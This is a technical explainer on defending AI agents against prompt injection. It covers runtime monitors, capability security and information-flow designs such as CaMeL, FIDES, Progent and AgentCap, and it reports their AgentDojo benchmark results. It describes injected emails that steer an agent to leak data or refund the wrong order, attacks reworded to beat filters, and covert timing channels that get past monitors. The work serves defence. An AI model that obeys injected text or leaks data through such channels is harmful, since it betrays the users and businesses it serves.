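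This works only if "sending" covers every action whose effect an outsider can see. A web request counts, and so does a refund, since the agent could encode information in the amount. Starting a new session must also clear the model's context and any notes it has saved. Otherwise the monitor would return to its first state while the agent still had the secret.

The drawback is that the monitor refuses the last two messages even if neither contains anything private. A support agent that can't write to anybody after looking up a customer is of little use. Schneider describes the general trade-off. If a stricter policy implies the one the developer wants, a monitor that enforces the stricter policy also enforces the other, but it may reject acceptable runs, and a policy that prevents every leak by forbidding every run rejects all of them.

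The shop can relax the rule and still keep part of the guarantee. After opening a customer's record, the agent might still be allowed to write to that customer, and a monitor can check this too from the run so far. If the agent opens a second customer's record in the same session, the monitor would have to stop it from writing to either customer, because the agent's context now contains data about both.

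The shop could give the agent a tool for contacting the courier that takes only an order number and sends a standard question. The shop's code would fill in the delivery address. The agent then couldn't describe the customer's bill, but it could still convey information by choosing which order to ask about. With 1,000 open orders, one choice can carry about ten bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the tool accepts only the order in the current complaint, the agent can choose only whether and when to ask. Labels on individual pieces of data can also make such rules more precise.

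### When permissions can change

So far the shop has set its agent's permissions, and the agent can't change them. Other agents can share documents, or start further agents and give them access. Suppose one rule lets any agent share its folders with its colleagues, and another lets an agent pass whatever it can read to the contractors it manages. Each rule seems reasonable, but together they let an agent share a folder of salaries with a colleague that manages contractors, and that colleague can pass it on to them.

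Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this problem using a table with a row for every user or program and a column for every object. Each cell contains the rights that the user or program has over the object, such as reading or writing. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, adds or removes rights, rows or columns. A right leaks when a command puts it in a cell that didn't contain it before, and they asked whether any sequence of permitted commands could leak a particular right.

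They proved that the question is undecidable in general. Their proof uses the table to imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer. The cells represent the machine's memory, and the commands carry out its steps. The right leaks only if the machine reaches a certain state. A program that could predict every leak could therefore predict whether any computation would reach that state, which theorists had already proved impossible. Goguen and Meseguer also warned that when users can pass rights to one another, it can be hard to tell whether anyone can violate security.

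As with grammars, restricted systems can be much easier to analyse. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that the question becomes decidable if each command makes only one elementary change. It is also decidable if no command can create new rows or columns, because the table can then take only a finite number of forms. For example, two agents, three folders and two kinds of right give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 yes-or-no entries, and therefore 2¹² = 4,096 possible tables. A computer can find every table reachable from the starting one and check whether any contains the forbidden right.

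Data flow can be decidable for a similar reason. Acharya and Gupta state that a program can check whether secret data stays where it should if there are finitely many security levels and groups of trusted servers. The program's answer applies to their model of the system, in which labels record where data came from. A real language model mixes everything in its context in ways that nobody can trace in detail, so a cautious analysis has to assume that any secret the language model has read may influence every later call. The analysis will report some leaks that could never happen, but it won't miss a leak just because the language model paraphrased the data.

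Monitors also combine better than tools do. Schneider's result implies that several monitors run together enforce all their policies at once. The shop can use one monitor for weekly refunds and add another for mail after a lookup without weakening the first, because each additional monitor can only make the agent refuse more. The support agent's permissions need no elaborate analysis, because none of its four tools can give anybody a new right.

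## What does capability security offer instead of filtering requests?

In capability security, a program can act on a file or an order only through a reference that also grants the right to act on it. So far, the support agent's policy has let the model name any order, and a gate has refused most of them. With capabilities, the agent cannot request an order unless someone has given it a reference to that order. This prevents a common failure in which a program uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them, but somebody still has to decide which references to hand out.

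### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells "a nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers in the 1970s. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions. Tymshare kept it in a directory called SYSX.

1. Tymshare's programmers made the compiler record statistics about its use in a file called STAT, also in SYSX.
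2. So that it could write this file, they gave the compiler a licence to write any file in SYSX.
3. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
4. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named BILL.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found the licence and agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

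The permission check worked as designed and correctly found that the compiler was allowed to write to BILL. The customer was not allowed to, but the request contained only the file's name, so the operating system couldn't tell that the name had come from the customer.

Checks inside the compiler would not have been much better. Customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, so the compiler couldn't refuse every request to do so. Its programmers couldn't have excluded SYSX, because the name didn't exist when they wrote the code, and some users might have had legitimate access to files there. A rule against BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have had to extend it whenever Tymshare added another.

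Tymshare then let programs choose between their own authority and the customer's. With the customer's authority, the request to open BILL would have failed. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and some authorities had nothing to do with files. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for two parties and couldn't keep their authority separate. The support agent is in the same position if a stranger's email quotes the number of another customer's order. The agent passes the number to the general refund tool, which uses the shop's key to the payment system, and that key is valid for every order.

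### Names that carry a right

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and confers the right to use it. The word comes from Dennis and Van Horn (1966), in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, which described a hypothetical operating system. Shapiro (2004), in *Thinking About Capabilities*, gives the classical definition as a pair:

capability = (object name, access rights)

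According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026), Mark Miller's 2006 thesis developed capability security into a general theory of how to combine programs securely.

With capabilities, Tymshare would have given the compiler a reference to STAT to use for statistics, and each customer would have supplied a reference to the file to use for debugging output. A customer without access to BILL would have no reference to it, and typing its name wouldn't create one. The compiler wouldn't need a list of sensitive files or the names of its output files.

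*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "ambient authority" for rights that a program exercises without selecting them. The paper compares this to doors that have no keys and open for the right person. With ordinary Unix file permissions, for example, a program requests a file by name, and whether the request succeeds depends on whose account the program runs under.

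Extensions for AI agents often have a lot of ambient authority. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that the open-source agent framework OpenClaw runs third-party extensions, called skills, with the agent's full system privileges. A skill that only needs to look up the weather can therefore also read the user's passwords. The firm Koi Security identified 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then in OpenClaw's marketplace.

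Computer scientists have often treated capabilities as equivalent to access-control lists, which record who may use each file. Both can represent the same table of users and files, one by rows and the other by columns. Miller and colleagues call this equivalence a myth, because the table doesn't show how programs name things or how rights change. With an access-control list, a program receives the name of a file and the permission to use it separately. The compiler caused damage by combining the name BILL, which came from a customer, with permission to write to that file, which came from Tymshare.

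Access-control lists also tend to assign rights to user accounts, since an administrator can't keep a list of every running program. A capability system can give each running program its own rights, so the shop could give its agent different rights for each email it answers.

### A refund for one order

A customer writes that the kettle from order K-1047 arrived broken. The shop could handle her email as follows:

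1. Before the model reads the email, the shop's code takes the sender's verified address and finds her orders.
2. For each order, the code creates a refund reference. This fixes the order and the account that paid, and sets a limit equal to the price less any earlier refunds.
3. The code starts a new session in which the agent has only these references, one for her customer record and one for replying to her.
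4. The model chooses a reference and an amount.

The model's call becomes shorter:

```
General tool:    refund(order="K-1047", amount=20.00, account="...")
Reference:       kettle_refund(amount=20.00)
```

The code behind `kettle_refund` checks the amount and subtracts each refund from the limit. If the email misleads the agent, the worst outcome for this order is an unjustified refund of 20 euros to the person who bought the kettle. The agent can't send the money to a stranger because the call has no account argument. If the email contains somebody else's order number, the number doesn't let the agent refund that order.

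The gate described earlier would allow much the same refunds and use the same database to decide. But the gate protects a tool that can refund any order, so a call that gets around it can do far more damage. With the reference, the amount is also the only thing that two programs can interpret differently.

A language model can only output text, so the shop has to represent a reference as text. If the reference were a long secret string in the model's context, the model could copy it into an email, and the recipient could use it. It is safer for the model to output a short label like `kettle_refund`, which the shop's code looks up in a table for that session. The label is useless outside the session. Unix gives a program a similar label, called a file descriptor, for each file it has opened. Miller and colleagues consider descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities.

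### Delegation and revocation

A program that holds a capability can pass it on, which is called delegation, or first make a weaker version, which is called attenuation. If *A*(*x*) is the set of actions that *x* can perform with the capability, then

*A*(delegate) ⊆ *A*(delegator)

Suppose the support agent asks a second agent to settle the claim for the kettle, and allows it refunds of up to 10 euros. Every refund that the second agent can make is one that the first could have made. Tallam's design for company agents applies this rule to whole chains of delegation. The last agent's authority is the intersection

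*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ

of the sets along the chain, without any capabilities that have expired. A hijacked agent in the middle can therefore pass on no more than it received. Tallam compares this to macaroons, access tokens whose added conditions can only restrict what the holder may do.

The rule alone doesn't limit totals. If the support agent lets three helpers request refunds of up to 10 euros each, every helper has less authority than the agent, but together they could request 30 euros for a 20-euro kettle. They won't get that much if each helper's reference works by calling `kettle_refund`, because `kettle_refund` keeps the running total.

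References that work through other references also let the shop withdraw access. The shop can give the agent a forwarder, which passes each request on to the refund code, and switch the forwarder off when the session ends. The agent still has its reference, but it no longer works, and neither do any weaker versions the agent has passed to helpers. Miller and colleagues trace this method to Redell's 1974 thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, and use it to answer the common claim that capabilities can't be revoked.

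Miller and colleagues argue that capability systems can stop rights from spreading, contrary to another common claim, because an agent can pass a capability to a helper only if it already has a reference to that helper. Rights can therefore travel only along existing references, and two groups of programs with no path between them will never gain access to each other. A developer can follow the references to find an upper limit on what a program could ever obtain. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that no algorithm can determine exactly what a program could obtain in every system of changing permissions, but a developer often needs only the upper limit.

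The claim about spreading rights goes back to a 1984 argument by Boebert. In his example, a program without security clearance stores a capability to write to a public file in that same file. A program with clearance reads the file, picks up the capability and uses it to publish secrets. The attack works if programs can store capabilities anywhere they can store data. Most capability systems, including Hardy's KeyKOS, keep capabilities separate from data, so the program with clearance would get no capability from reading the public file's data. This separation is much harder to enforce where capabilities are strings of characters, which is another reason to keep them out of the model's context.

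Miller (2003) told a mailing list in *Notice of New Thread* that the USENIX Security conference had rejected the paper. Jerry Leichter, whose criticism Frantz (2015) quotes in a reply, thought it made excellent points but cheated a bit by answering objections with extensions to the capability model. That criticism seems a little unfair when applied to revocation, since forwarders were nearly thirty years old by 2003. But a developer has to plan for forwarders, because nobody can revoke a direct reference after handing it out.

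### Caja and ADsafe

In the late 2000s, web companies tried to use capabilities to contain advertisements and small applications that outsiders had written for their sites. Normally, every script on a page runs with the page's full rights. Miller, Samuel and colleagues (2008) described Google's Caja, which only allowed scripts written in a restricted form of JavaScript. A script could not use the page's global variables and received only the objects that the page passed to it. Douglas Crockford's ADsafe did something similar for advertisements. A checker called JSLint rejected code that used dangerous features, and a library gave the code that passed wrapped versions of page elements with reduced powers.

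Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly, in *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* (2010), worked out what a language must guarantee for this to be safe. Suppose a component *t* runs on a page that also contains a component *u*. If *t* can't write anything that affects *u*'s authority, that authority must stay the same. Otherwise it may grow, but only within this limit:

authority of *u* afterwards ⊆ authority of *u* before ∪ authority of *t* ∪ rights to newly created objects

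Maffeis and colleagues call a language authority safe if it guarantees both rules. They proved that every capability-safe language, as they define it, is authority safe. They also proved that a page can then isolate components by choosing their initial rights, so that no component can write what a later one can read and none can access anything forbidden.

Maffeis and colleagues applied this result to Cajita, the core language of Caja, and proved it capability safe. Cajita had no formal specification, so they reconstructed its design from the published code and simplified it. The proof depends on the functions Cajita uses to read and change objects working correctly, and it doesn't cover Google's implementation. They also proved that another subset of JavaScript, which doesn't use capabilities, was authority safe, so there are other ways to isolate programs.

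While preparing the proofs, the researchers found flaws in ADsafe and in a similar system at Facebook. In one ADsafe flaw, a value looked harmless when the library checked it but became something else when the library used it. In others, a library function returned an object that gave access to the rest of the page. Applications on Facebook could use JavaScript's inheritance rules to reach built-in functions that every application on the page shared. By changing those functions, one application could take over the whole sandbox. In most of these cases, the sandboxed code obtained a reference that nobody had meant to give it.

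Politz, Eliopoulos and colleagues, in *ADsafety* (2011), went further and checked ADsafe's real code. They defined a type that covers every value an advertisement's script may hold, then used a type checker to test whether ADsafe's functions return only such values when they receive only such values. Unwrapped page elements have a different type, so the checker reports any function that might leak one. It checked the library's 1,800 lines in 20 seconds, except for eleven lines it could not handle.

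Crockford had intended ADsafe to guarantee four properties:

| Intended property of an outsider's script | Result |
|---|---|
| It can't load new code | Proved, after repairs |
| It can't obtain an unwrapped page element | Proved, after repairs |
| It can't change the page outside its own area | Beyond the tools |
| It can't communicate with another outsider's script | False, and Crockford withdrew the claim |

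The repairs fixed several bugs. JSLint had missed forbidden field names written in quotation marks, so a script could construct a fake page element and use it to get a real one from the library. Many functions also didn't check that their inputs were text. Crockford had promised a prize to anyone whose malicious code passed JSLint, and he conceded that he owed one.

Both projects started with a language full of hidden routes between objects and had to remove them. The reference graph limits what a program can do only if it contains every route. The same problem arises if the shop gives an AI agent carefully limited references and also a shell with the rights of the shop's main account.

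### Why Google retired Caja

Google began to abandon Caja years before it officially ended the project. In October 2015, Gupta (2015), in *Google Apps Script*, announced that Google's scripting service would drop its two older sandbox modes, which Google's documentation confirms used Caja. Iframes, which are separate pages inside a page that the browser isolates, replaced them. They made applications faster, worked with more JavaScript libraries and imposed far fewer restrictions on developers.

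Google archived Caja on 31 January 2021. In its notice, Google said that nobody had kept Caja up to date with research on web security, and that Google engineers and outsiders had reported several vulnerabilities. It didn't blame the capability model. Caja needed constant work because it had to control every feature of a language that browsers kept extending, whereas browser makers were already maintaining iframes.

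Some of the work continues. *Google Caja*, a former team member's account, reports that *Secure ECMAScript* and *Hardened JavaScript* apply the same ideas, and that the company Agoric funds both and uses them for smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that often control money).

Capabilities are easier to enforce in an operating system, where programs already need the kernel to open files and connections. FreeBSD's Capsicum builds on file descriptors. A program first opens the files it needs and then enters capability mode. After that, the kernel blocks it from opening files by their full path, and the program can use only descriptors it already holds, receives from other programs or derives from these. It can also restrict a descriptor, for instance to reading. A word-counting program that has opened `kettles.txt` and entered capability mode can't open the developer's password file, even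 if a malicious text file exploits a bug in the program.

### Misuse of granted rights

A capability doesn't prevent misuse of the right it grants. The compiler could still have written nonsense into STAT, and the support agent can still refund a working kettle. Miller and colleagues accept that no security model can stop people from writing bad programs, and claim only that capabilities make it easier to write reliable ones.

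Even for confused deputies, part of the solution depends on the program remembering what each reference is for. Miller and colleagues warn that a deputy that tries every reference until one works can be confused again. The compiler's programmers could write code that always used one reference for statistics and the other for debugging. A language model has to choose each time, and a stranger's text can influence its choice. If the support agent answers two customers in one session and holds refund references for both, an email from the first could lead it to use the second customer's reference. A separate session for each email avoids this, because the agent doesn't have the other customer's reference.

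### Covert channels

Programs can also communicate without any reference to each other, so following the references doesn't reveal every channel between them. Lampson described such routes in 1973 as covert channels, meaning that nobody designed them for communication. For example, two agent sessions might share a computer but no files or connections. One could keep the processor busy for a second to signal a 1 and leave it idle to signal a 0, while the other measures how long its own work takes.

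Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), claim only overt confinement, which doesn't cover covert channels. A covert channel is less harmful if capabilities are separate from data, because it can then leak secrets as bits without transferring any rights. If a capability is just a secret string, the channel can transfer the capability too.

The safest precaution is to keep the secret away from the program, because a program can't leak what it never received, whatever channels it has. In a description that Open Hub reposted, Caja's developers proposed putting a user's data in objects that a page could display but scripts couldn't read. The support agent's courier tool likewise fills in the customer's address without showing it to the model.

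### Who hands out the references

Code can create a fine-grained reference only if it can identify what the reference should point to. In the kettle example, the shop's code could do this because it could find the sender's orders from her address. If she writes from a new address, or asks about a present her brother ordered, the code won't find the right order. The shop then has to identify the order some other way or give the agent broader rights.

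Granting a capability sometimes takes no extra effort. Tymshare's customers already had to tell the compiler where to put the debugging output, so they could have passed a capability instead of a file name. Hardy considered it a sign of poor design that the old system used one mechanism to specify the file and another to authorize its use. A customer's click on "Request a refund" next to an order on the shop's website can likewise both select the order and create the reference, but an email includes no such click. CaMeL, a defence for agents, bases its limits on the user's trusted request, which works only if the request is specific enough.

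The bookkeeping may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Hardy, who worked for Key Logic, the company behind KeyKOS, had feared that capabilities would fill most of a computer's storage. But systems built on them turned out to be usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms. Systems that added capabilities to their existing mechanisms did less well, and sometimes had the disadvantages of both. Most companies would be adding capabilities in this way, since their payment and customer systems already use accounts and passwords.

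Commercial pressure also favours broad grants. In their 2010 talk *On the (Same) Origin of Scripties*, Google engineers Nagra and Samuel argued that the social networks that gave outside developers the most authority would grow, and that no network could predict every threat. They suggested putting a controllable layer around each resource from the start, granting authority generously and reducing it later. A shop could do this with forwarders and narrow them once it knows what its agent needs, but until then a misled agent could use all the broad rights it was granted.

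## How well do capability and information-flow designs protect agents in tests?

In their developers' own tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, capability and information-flow designs cut attack success rates from as much as 46 percent to about 5 percent or less. The strictest designs also stopped agents from finishing many ordinary tasks. Agents fail most often under these designs when the user's request leaves the important decisions to a message or web page that the agent has not yet read.

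The strictest designs follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*).

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, builds on Willison's idea of using two language models. The privileged model receives the trusted request and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads that text and answers questions about it, but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, which the privileged model can refer to without seeing their contents.

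CaMeL's privileged model writes a complete program before either of the system's two models reads any untrusted text. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the values against a policy before every tool call.

Suppose an employee at the shop types this request: "Read the newest complaint. If the customer reports damage, refund 20 euros on the order and confirm by email." The refund tool always pays the account that paid for the order. In simplified form, the program might be:

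```
mail    = read_mail("newest complaint")
order   = quarantined("Which order is this about?", mail.body)
damaged = quarantined("Does the customer report damage?", mail.body)
if damaged:
    refund(order, amount=20)
    send_mail(to=mail.sender, body="We have refunded your order.")
```

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to send the shop's customer list to a stranger. The instruction never reaches the privileged model. It may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only put a wrong value into `order` or `damaged`.

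| Part of the run | Can the email change it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools the program can call | No | The privileged model chose them in advance |
| Amount of the refund | No | The program contains the number 20 |
| Recipient of the confirmation | No | The mail server supplies the verified sender |
| Order number | Yes | The quarantined model takes it from the email |
| Whether the shop pays | Yes | The quarantined model judges the complaint |

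The policy matters in the last two rows. The interpreter has recorded that the order number came from the email's body, so a policy can require that the order belong to the sender. Without it, the shop might refund somebody else's order. A customer who lies about the damage gets the 20 euros with or without the policy.

CaMeL also has a strict mode, which tracks implicit flows. These occur when untrusted data determines whether something happens, without supplying any of the values. The refund above depends on `damaged`, so strict mode treats the whole refund as influenced by the email, even if the employee had typed the order number. A policy that requires trusted origins for refunds would then block it.

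The privileged model has to write code for a tool's result before seeing it, so it needs a description of the result's structure in advance. An ordinary agent can work out the structure from the result itself. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't specify this structure, so the researchers had to add it for every tool. They consider this a small, one-time job for a developer.

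### Labels that travel with data

Microsoft's FIDES lets the model choose each step as it goes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES labels every piece of data and checks the labels before each call. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), such labels most commonly cover integrity (whether the data is trusted) and confidentiality (who may read it).

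This is a form of mandatory access control, in which the system fixes the rules and neither the user's program nor the model can relax them. If the agent combines two pieces of data *a* and *b*, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who could read both may read it:

readers(*ab*) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*)

For example, the customer and the shop may read the customer's record, and the courier and the shop may read the courier's email. Only the shop may read a text based on both, so FIDES would refuse to send it to the courier. The shop could give the delivery address a separate label that lists the courier as a reader.

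Once the model has read one untrusted email, everything it writes is labeled untrusted. Costa and colleagues tested a basic agent that tracked these labels but did nothing to stop them from spreading. When the researchers enforced their policies, the share of banking tasks the agent completed fell from 98.8 to 37.5 percent, and the share of Slack workspace tasks fell from 93.3 to 20.0 percent.

FIDES limits the spread by hiding data from the model. It could handle the complaint like this:

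1. The mail tool returns the sender's address as trusted and the body as untrusted.
2. FIDES stores the body in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the model's context remains trusted.
3. The model asks an isolated model whether the body reports damage, and permits only "yes" or "no" as the answer.
4. The model reads the answer. Its context now contains one bit of untrusted information, which a policy may accept because one bit can't carry an instruction.
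5. FIDES checks the labels of the refund call and its arguments before the tool runs.

A policy can set different rules for different arguments, such as requiring a trusted recipient for a message but accepting untrusted text. Costa and colleagues left the restricted answers of step 3 out of the version they tested, because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them.

The formal guarantee is explicit secrecy, which covers secrets that the agent copies into something an outsider can see. It doesn't cover what an outsider might infer from the agent's choice of calls. Noninterference would cover both, but Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

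### Permissions derived from the request

Progent leaves the agent as it is and puts a policy between the agent and its tools. A model writes the policy from the user's request, and ordinary code applies it to each call. For a request to refund order K-1047, the policy might contain this rule:

```
allow refund when order == "K-1047" and amount <= 20
```

Progent refuses any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it. A company can add permanent rules that the policy for a single task can't weaken.

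The agent may learn something during the task that calls for a different policy, so the model can propose changes. This is risky because the model may have just read a stranger's text. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, therefore have a solver, a program that reasons about logical conditions, compare the two policies. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only when

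*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Lowering the limit to 10 euros passes this test, but raising it to 50 fails because the new policy would allow a refund of 30 euros that the old one refused. A person or a preset rule must approve any such expansion, so between approvals the agent's permissions can only shrink, whatever the model has read.

Shi and colleagues approved every expansion in their main test to simulate a careless user, so the test didn't rely on this guarantee. Attack success still fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, so the model evidently seldom proposed a harmful expansion. The first policy without updates reduced attack success to 2.5 percent. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent.

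Shavit's auditing program, which also compares calls with a plan written from the request, shows how much each kind of rule contributes. The plan is an intent graph, with goals as its nodes and arrows for steps that must come first. Shavit replayed logged runs on 76 tasks and added the rules one after another:

| Rules in force | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks with a flagged call |
|---|---|---|
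| None | 45.7% | None |
| Permitted tools | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Permitted tools and argument values | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| Tools, values and order of steps | 3.3% | 40.4% |

Limiting the agent to a list of tools for each task prevented most of the attacks. AgentDojo includes a simple defence in which a model selects the relevant tools before the agent starts. With this defence, 6.5 percent of attacks succeeded on the same tasks, and the agent completed no fewer tasks than without it.

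The rules about order had the worst trade-off between false alarms and protection. Many false alarms came from harmless lookups, so Shavit exempted tools that only read the user's own data. With the order rules also removed, the audit blocked 8.8 percent of harmless tasks, and 4.3 percent of attacks reached a harmful step. A second model then reviewed the remaining flagged calls without seeing any tool results. It released a quarter of the harmless calls and none of the 226 harmful ones.

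### Signed permissions

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a layer between an agent and its tools. The model proposes a call and states its purpose. If the policy allows the call, AgentCap issues a capability, which is a signed token that names the agent, session, action and resource. A separate gateway checks the token before the tool runs.

In AgentCap's sample policy, a token for a bank transfer lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. To get one, the agent must already have permission to check the balance, and the recipient must be supported by trusted context. If the account number appears only in untrusted text, AgentCap blocks the payment. An agent can pass a token to a helper, but the helper's version can't have a larger budget or a longer lifetime than the original.

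This is closer to per-call authorization than to the `kettle_refund` reference in the shop example, because the model still specifies the recipient and a policy checks it. The token mainly prevents anyone from reusing the approval for another purpose.

AgentCap also gives every agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8. Each refused call multiplies the score by 0.7, so three refusals reduce it to 0.27, and the agent loses all its permissions. The sample policy requires a score of 0.8 for a bank transfer, so a single refused call suspends transfers, even if it was an honest mistake. Under the default formula, the agent needs 79 normal calls to regain that score.

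### Results on AgentDojo

Most of these tests used fixed attack texts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead used a model to revise the injected text up to six times for each target, based only on whether earlier versions had succeeded. It independently tested CaMeL and Progent, along with eight other defences, on five models. It covered AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings but not its office suite.

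Each arrow in this table points from the result without the defence to the result with it. The FIDES figures for completed tasks are averages over the four settings.

| Design and tester | Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, Ma and colleagues | AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% → 0.0% | 66.7% → 26.3% | Longer model outputs |
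| CaMeL, Ma and colleagues | AutoDojo, GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% → 1.8% | 77.2% → 52.6% | Longer model outputs |
| Progent, Ma and colleagues | AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% → 7.7% | 66.7% → 63.2% | Model calls for the policy |
| Progent, Ma and colleagues | AutoDojo, GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% → 1.5% | 77.2% → 73.7% | Model calls for the policy |
| Progent, Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Roughly unchanged | Model calls for the policy |
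| FIDES, Costa and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 cases → 0 | 84.3% → 50.0% | Calls to the isolated model |
| AgentCap, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 81.4% → 78.4% | Under 0.2 ms per check |
| AgentCap, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0.0% | 7.2 points lower | Under 0.2 ms per check |
| Intent graph, Shavit | AgentDojo logs, GPT-4o | 45.7% → 3.3% | 67.1% → 41.7% (estimate) | 3.6 seconds per task |

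When Li and colleagues tested ToolFence, they also ran CaMeL and found it much slower than lightweight defences, because the programs it generates are longer than ordinary tool calls.

The rows can't be read as a ranking because the tests used different versions of AgentDojo with different numbers of cases. In the replays, Shavit assumes that an agent gives up after a flagged call, which overstates security because a real agent might find another route. Shavit also counts every interrupted task as a failure, although a real agent might recover. Results for recent models vary too. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off, followed a third of the injections in Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's test, while GPT-5.2 followed none in Shavit's 20 live runs.

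The table gives completion rates without an attack because rates under attack can mislead. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some of AgentDojo's injections overwrite information the user's task needs. For example, an injection may replace the bill the agent has to pay, which makes the task impossible for any agent.

FIDES's zero means that no attack broke its policy. AgentDojo's own code still counted three successful attacks, in Slack. Costa and colleagues inspected such cases by hand and excluded those where FIDES had blocked the call, where the policy permitted the action, or where the attack changed only some text. They had also labelled as untrusted exactly the kinds of data that the benchmark's attacks use. A company would have to choose its labels without knowing where an attack will come from.

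Similarly, people who had read the benchmark's tool descriptions and user tasks wrote AgentCap's policies, though they finalized them before the test and wrote no rules against particular attack texts. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o either targeted only the agent's written answer or used an argument or data field that the policy did not cover. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, attack success fell from 23.2 to 8.6 percent with GPT-4o and from 12.0 percent to zero with GPT-5.4.

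### Attackers who adapt

Adapting the attacks helped most against filters that look for suspicious text. The filter PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0 percent of the adapted ones succeeded. With CaMeL, the attack success rate on that model was zero for both kinds of attack, and it never exceeded 1.8 percent on the other four models. Ma and colleagues explain that CaMeL restricts where a tool's arguments may come from, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording an instruction, provided the policy is right.

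Progent blocked attacks nearly as well as CaMeL on most models and completed far more tasks. On AgentDojo, the adapted attacks succeeded most often against Progent with GPT-4o-mini, at a rate of 7.7 percent. An attacker who studied a particular defence for weeks might do better than six automatic revisions of an attack. Nobody has published comparable results for FIDES, AgentCap or the intent-graph audit, whose developers all used fixed attacks.

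The security benefit also depends on the model. Without any defence, only 1.8 percent of the adapted attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL reduced this to 0.5 percent, but the share of tasks completed fell from 70.2 to 40.4 percent. On these figures alone, few companies would accept so large a loss for so small a gain. The case for using CaMeL with such a model depends on its limits still holding when an attack does manipulate the model.

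Progent has done less well on task completion in repeat tests. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran its released code with GPT-4o, and it completed 68.0 percent of tasks, compared with about 81 percent for the unprotected agent. Ma and colleagues found that Progent lowered task completion by 3.5 to 10.6 points on AgentDojo. They also tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks in coding, shopping and daily life. With GPT-4o-mini, Progent completed 6.7 percent of those tasks, compared with 46.7 percent for the unprotected agent, and 12.7 percent of the adapted attacks succeeded. ROPE, a design by some of the same researchers that checks where sensitive arguments come from, completed 43.3 percent of the tasks and let through 2.9 percent of the adapted attacks.

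### When the plan depends on a stranger's text

CaMeL reduced task completion much more in some settings than in others. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 55.0 percent of travel tasks, the same as the unprotected agent. In Slack, it completed 23.8 percent, compared with 95.2 percent for the unprotected agent. Travel requests usually specify what the user wants, such as the best-rated hotel under a certain price. For Slack requests, the agent often has to read a message or web page to find out what to do.

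Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by this property, calling a task data-dependent if the right sequence of calls depends on what the tools return. Only 5 percent of office tasks and 10 percent of travel tasks are data-dependent, compared with 43 or 44 percent of Slack and banking tasks. FIDES failed many of the data-dependent tasks by design. For instance, if a user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, the agent can no longer make payments after reading the file.

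A better model helps with some of the rest, because hidden variables are hard to use correctly. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of travel tasks, up from 41 percent with GPT-4o. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES with o1 came within 6.3 percent of an ordinary agent, but they made that comparison with the policy checks switched off.

Ma and colleagues divided tasks by how much the user had specified. With no defence, adapted attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 32.3 percent of cases where the request specified everything, 60.5 percent where it left out a value such as the payee, and 79.2 percent where it left the action itself to outside text. Progent reduced the last figure to 8.3 percent, but partly because its policy for such requests often allows only reading, which also prevents the agent from doing the job.

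The shop's standing instruction to answer support mail is of this last kind. CaMeL can't write a program for it without knowing whether a customer wants a refund, a replacement or an invoice. The shop could write a short list of such jobs and let the isolated model pick one for each email. A stranger's email could still make the model pick the wrong job, but only one from the list.

### What the design patterns give up

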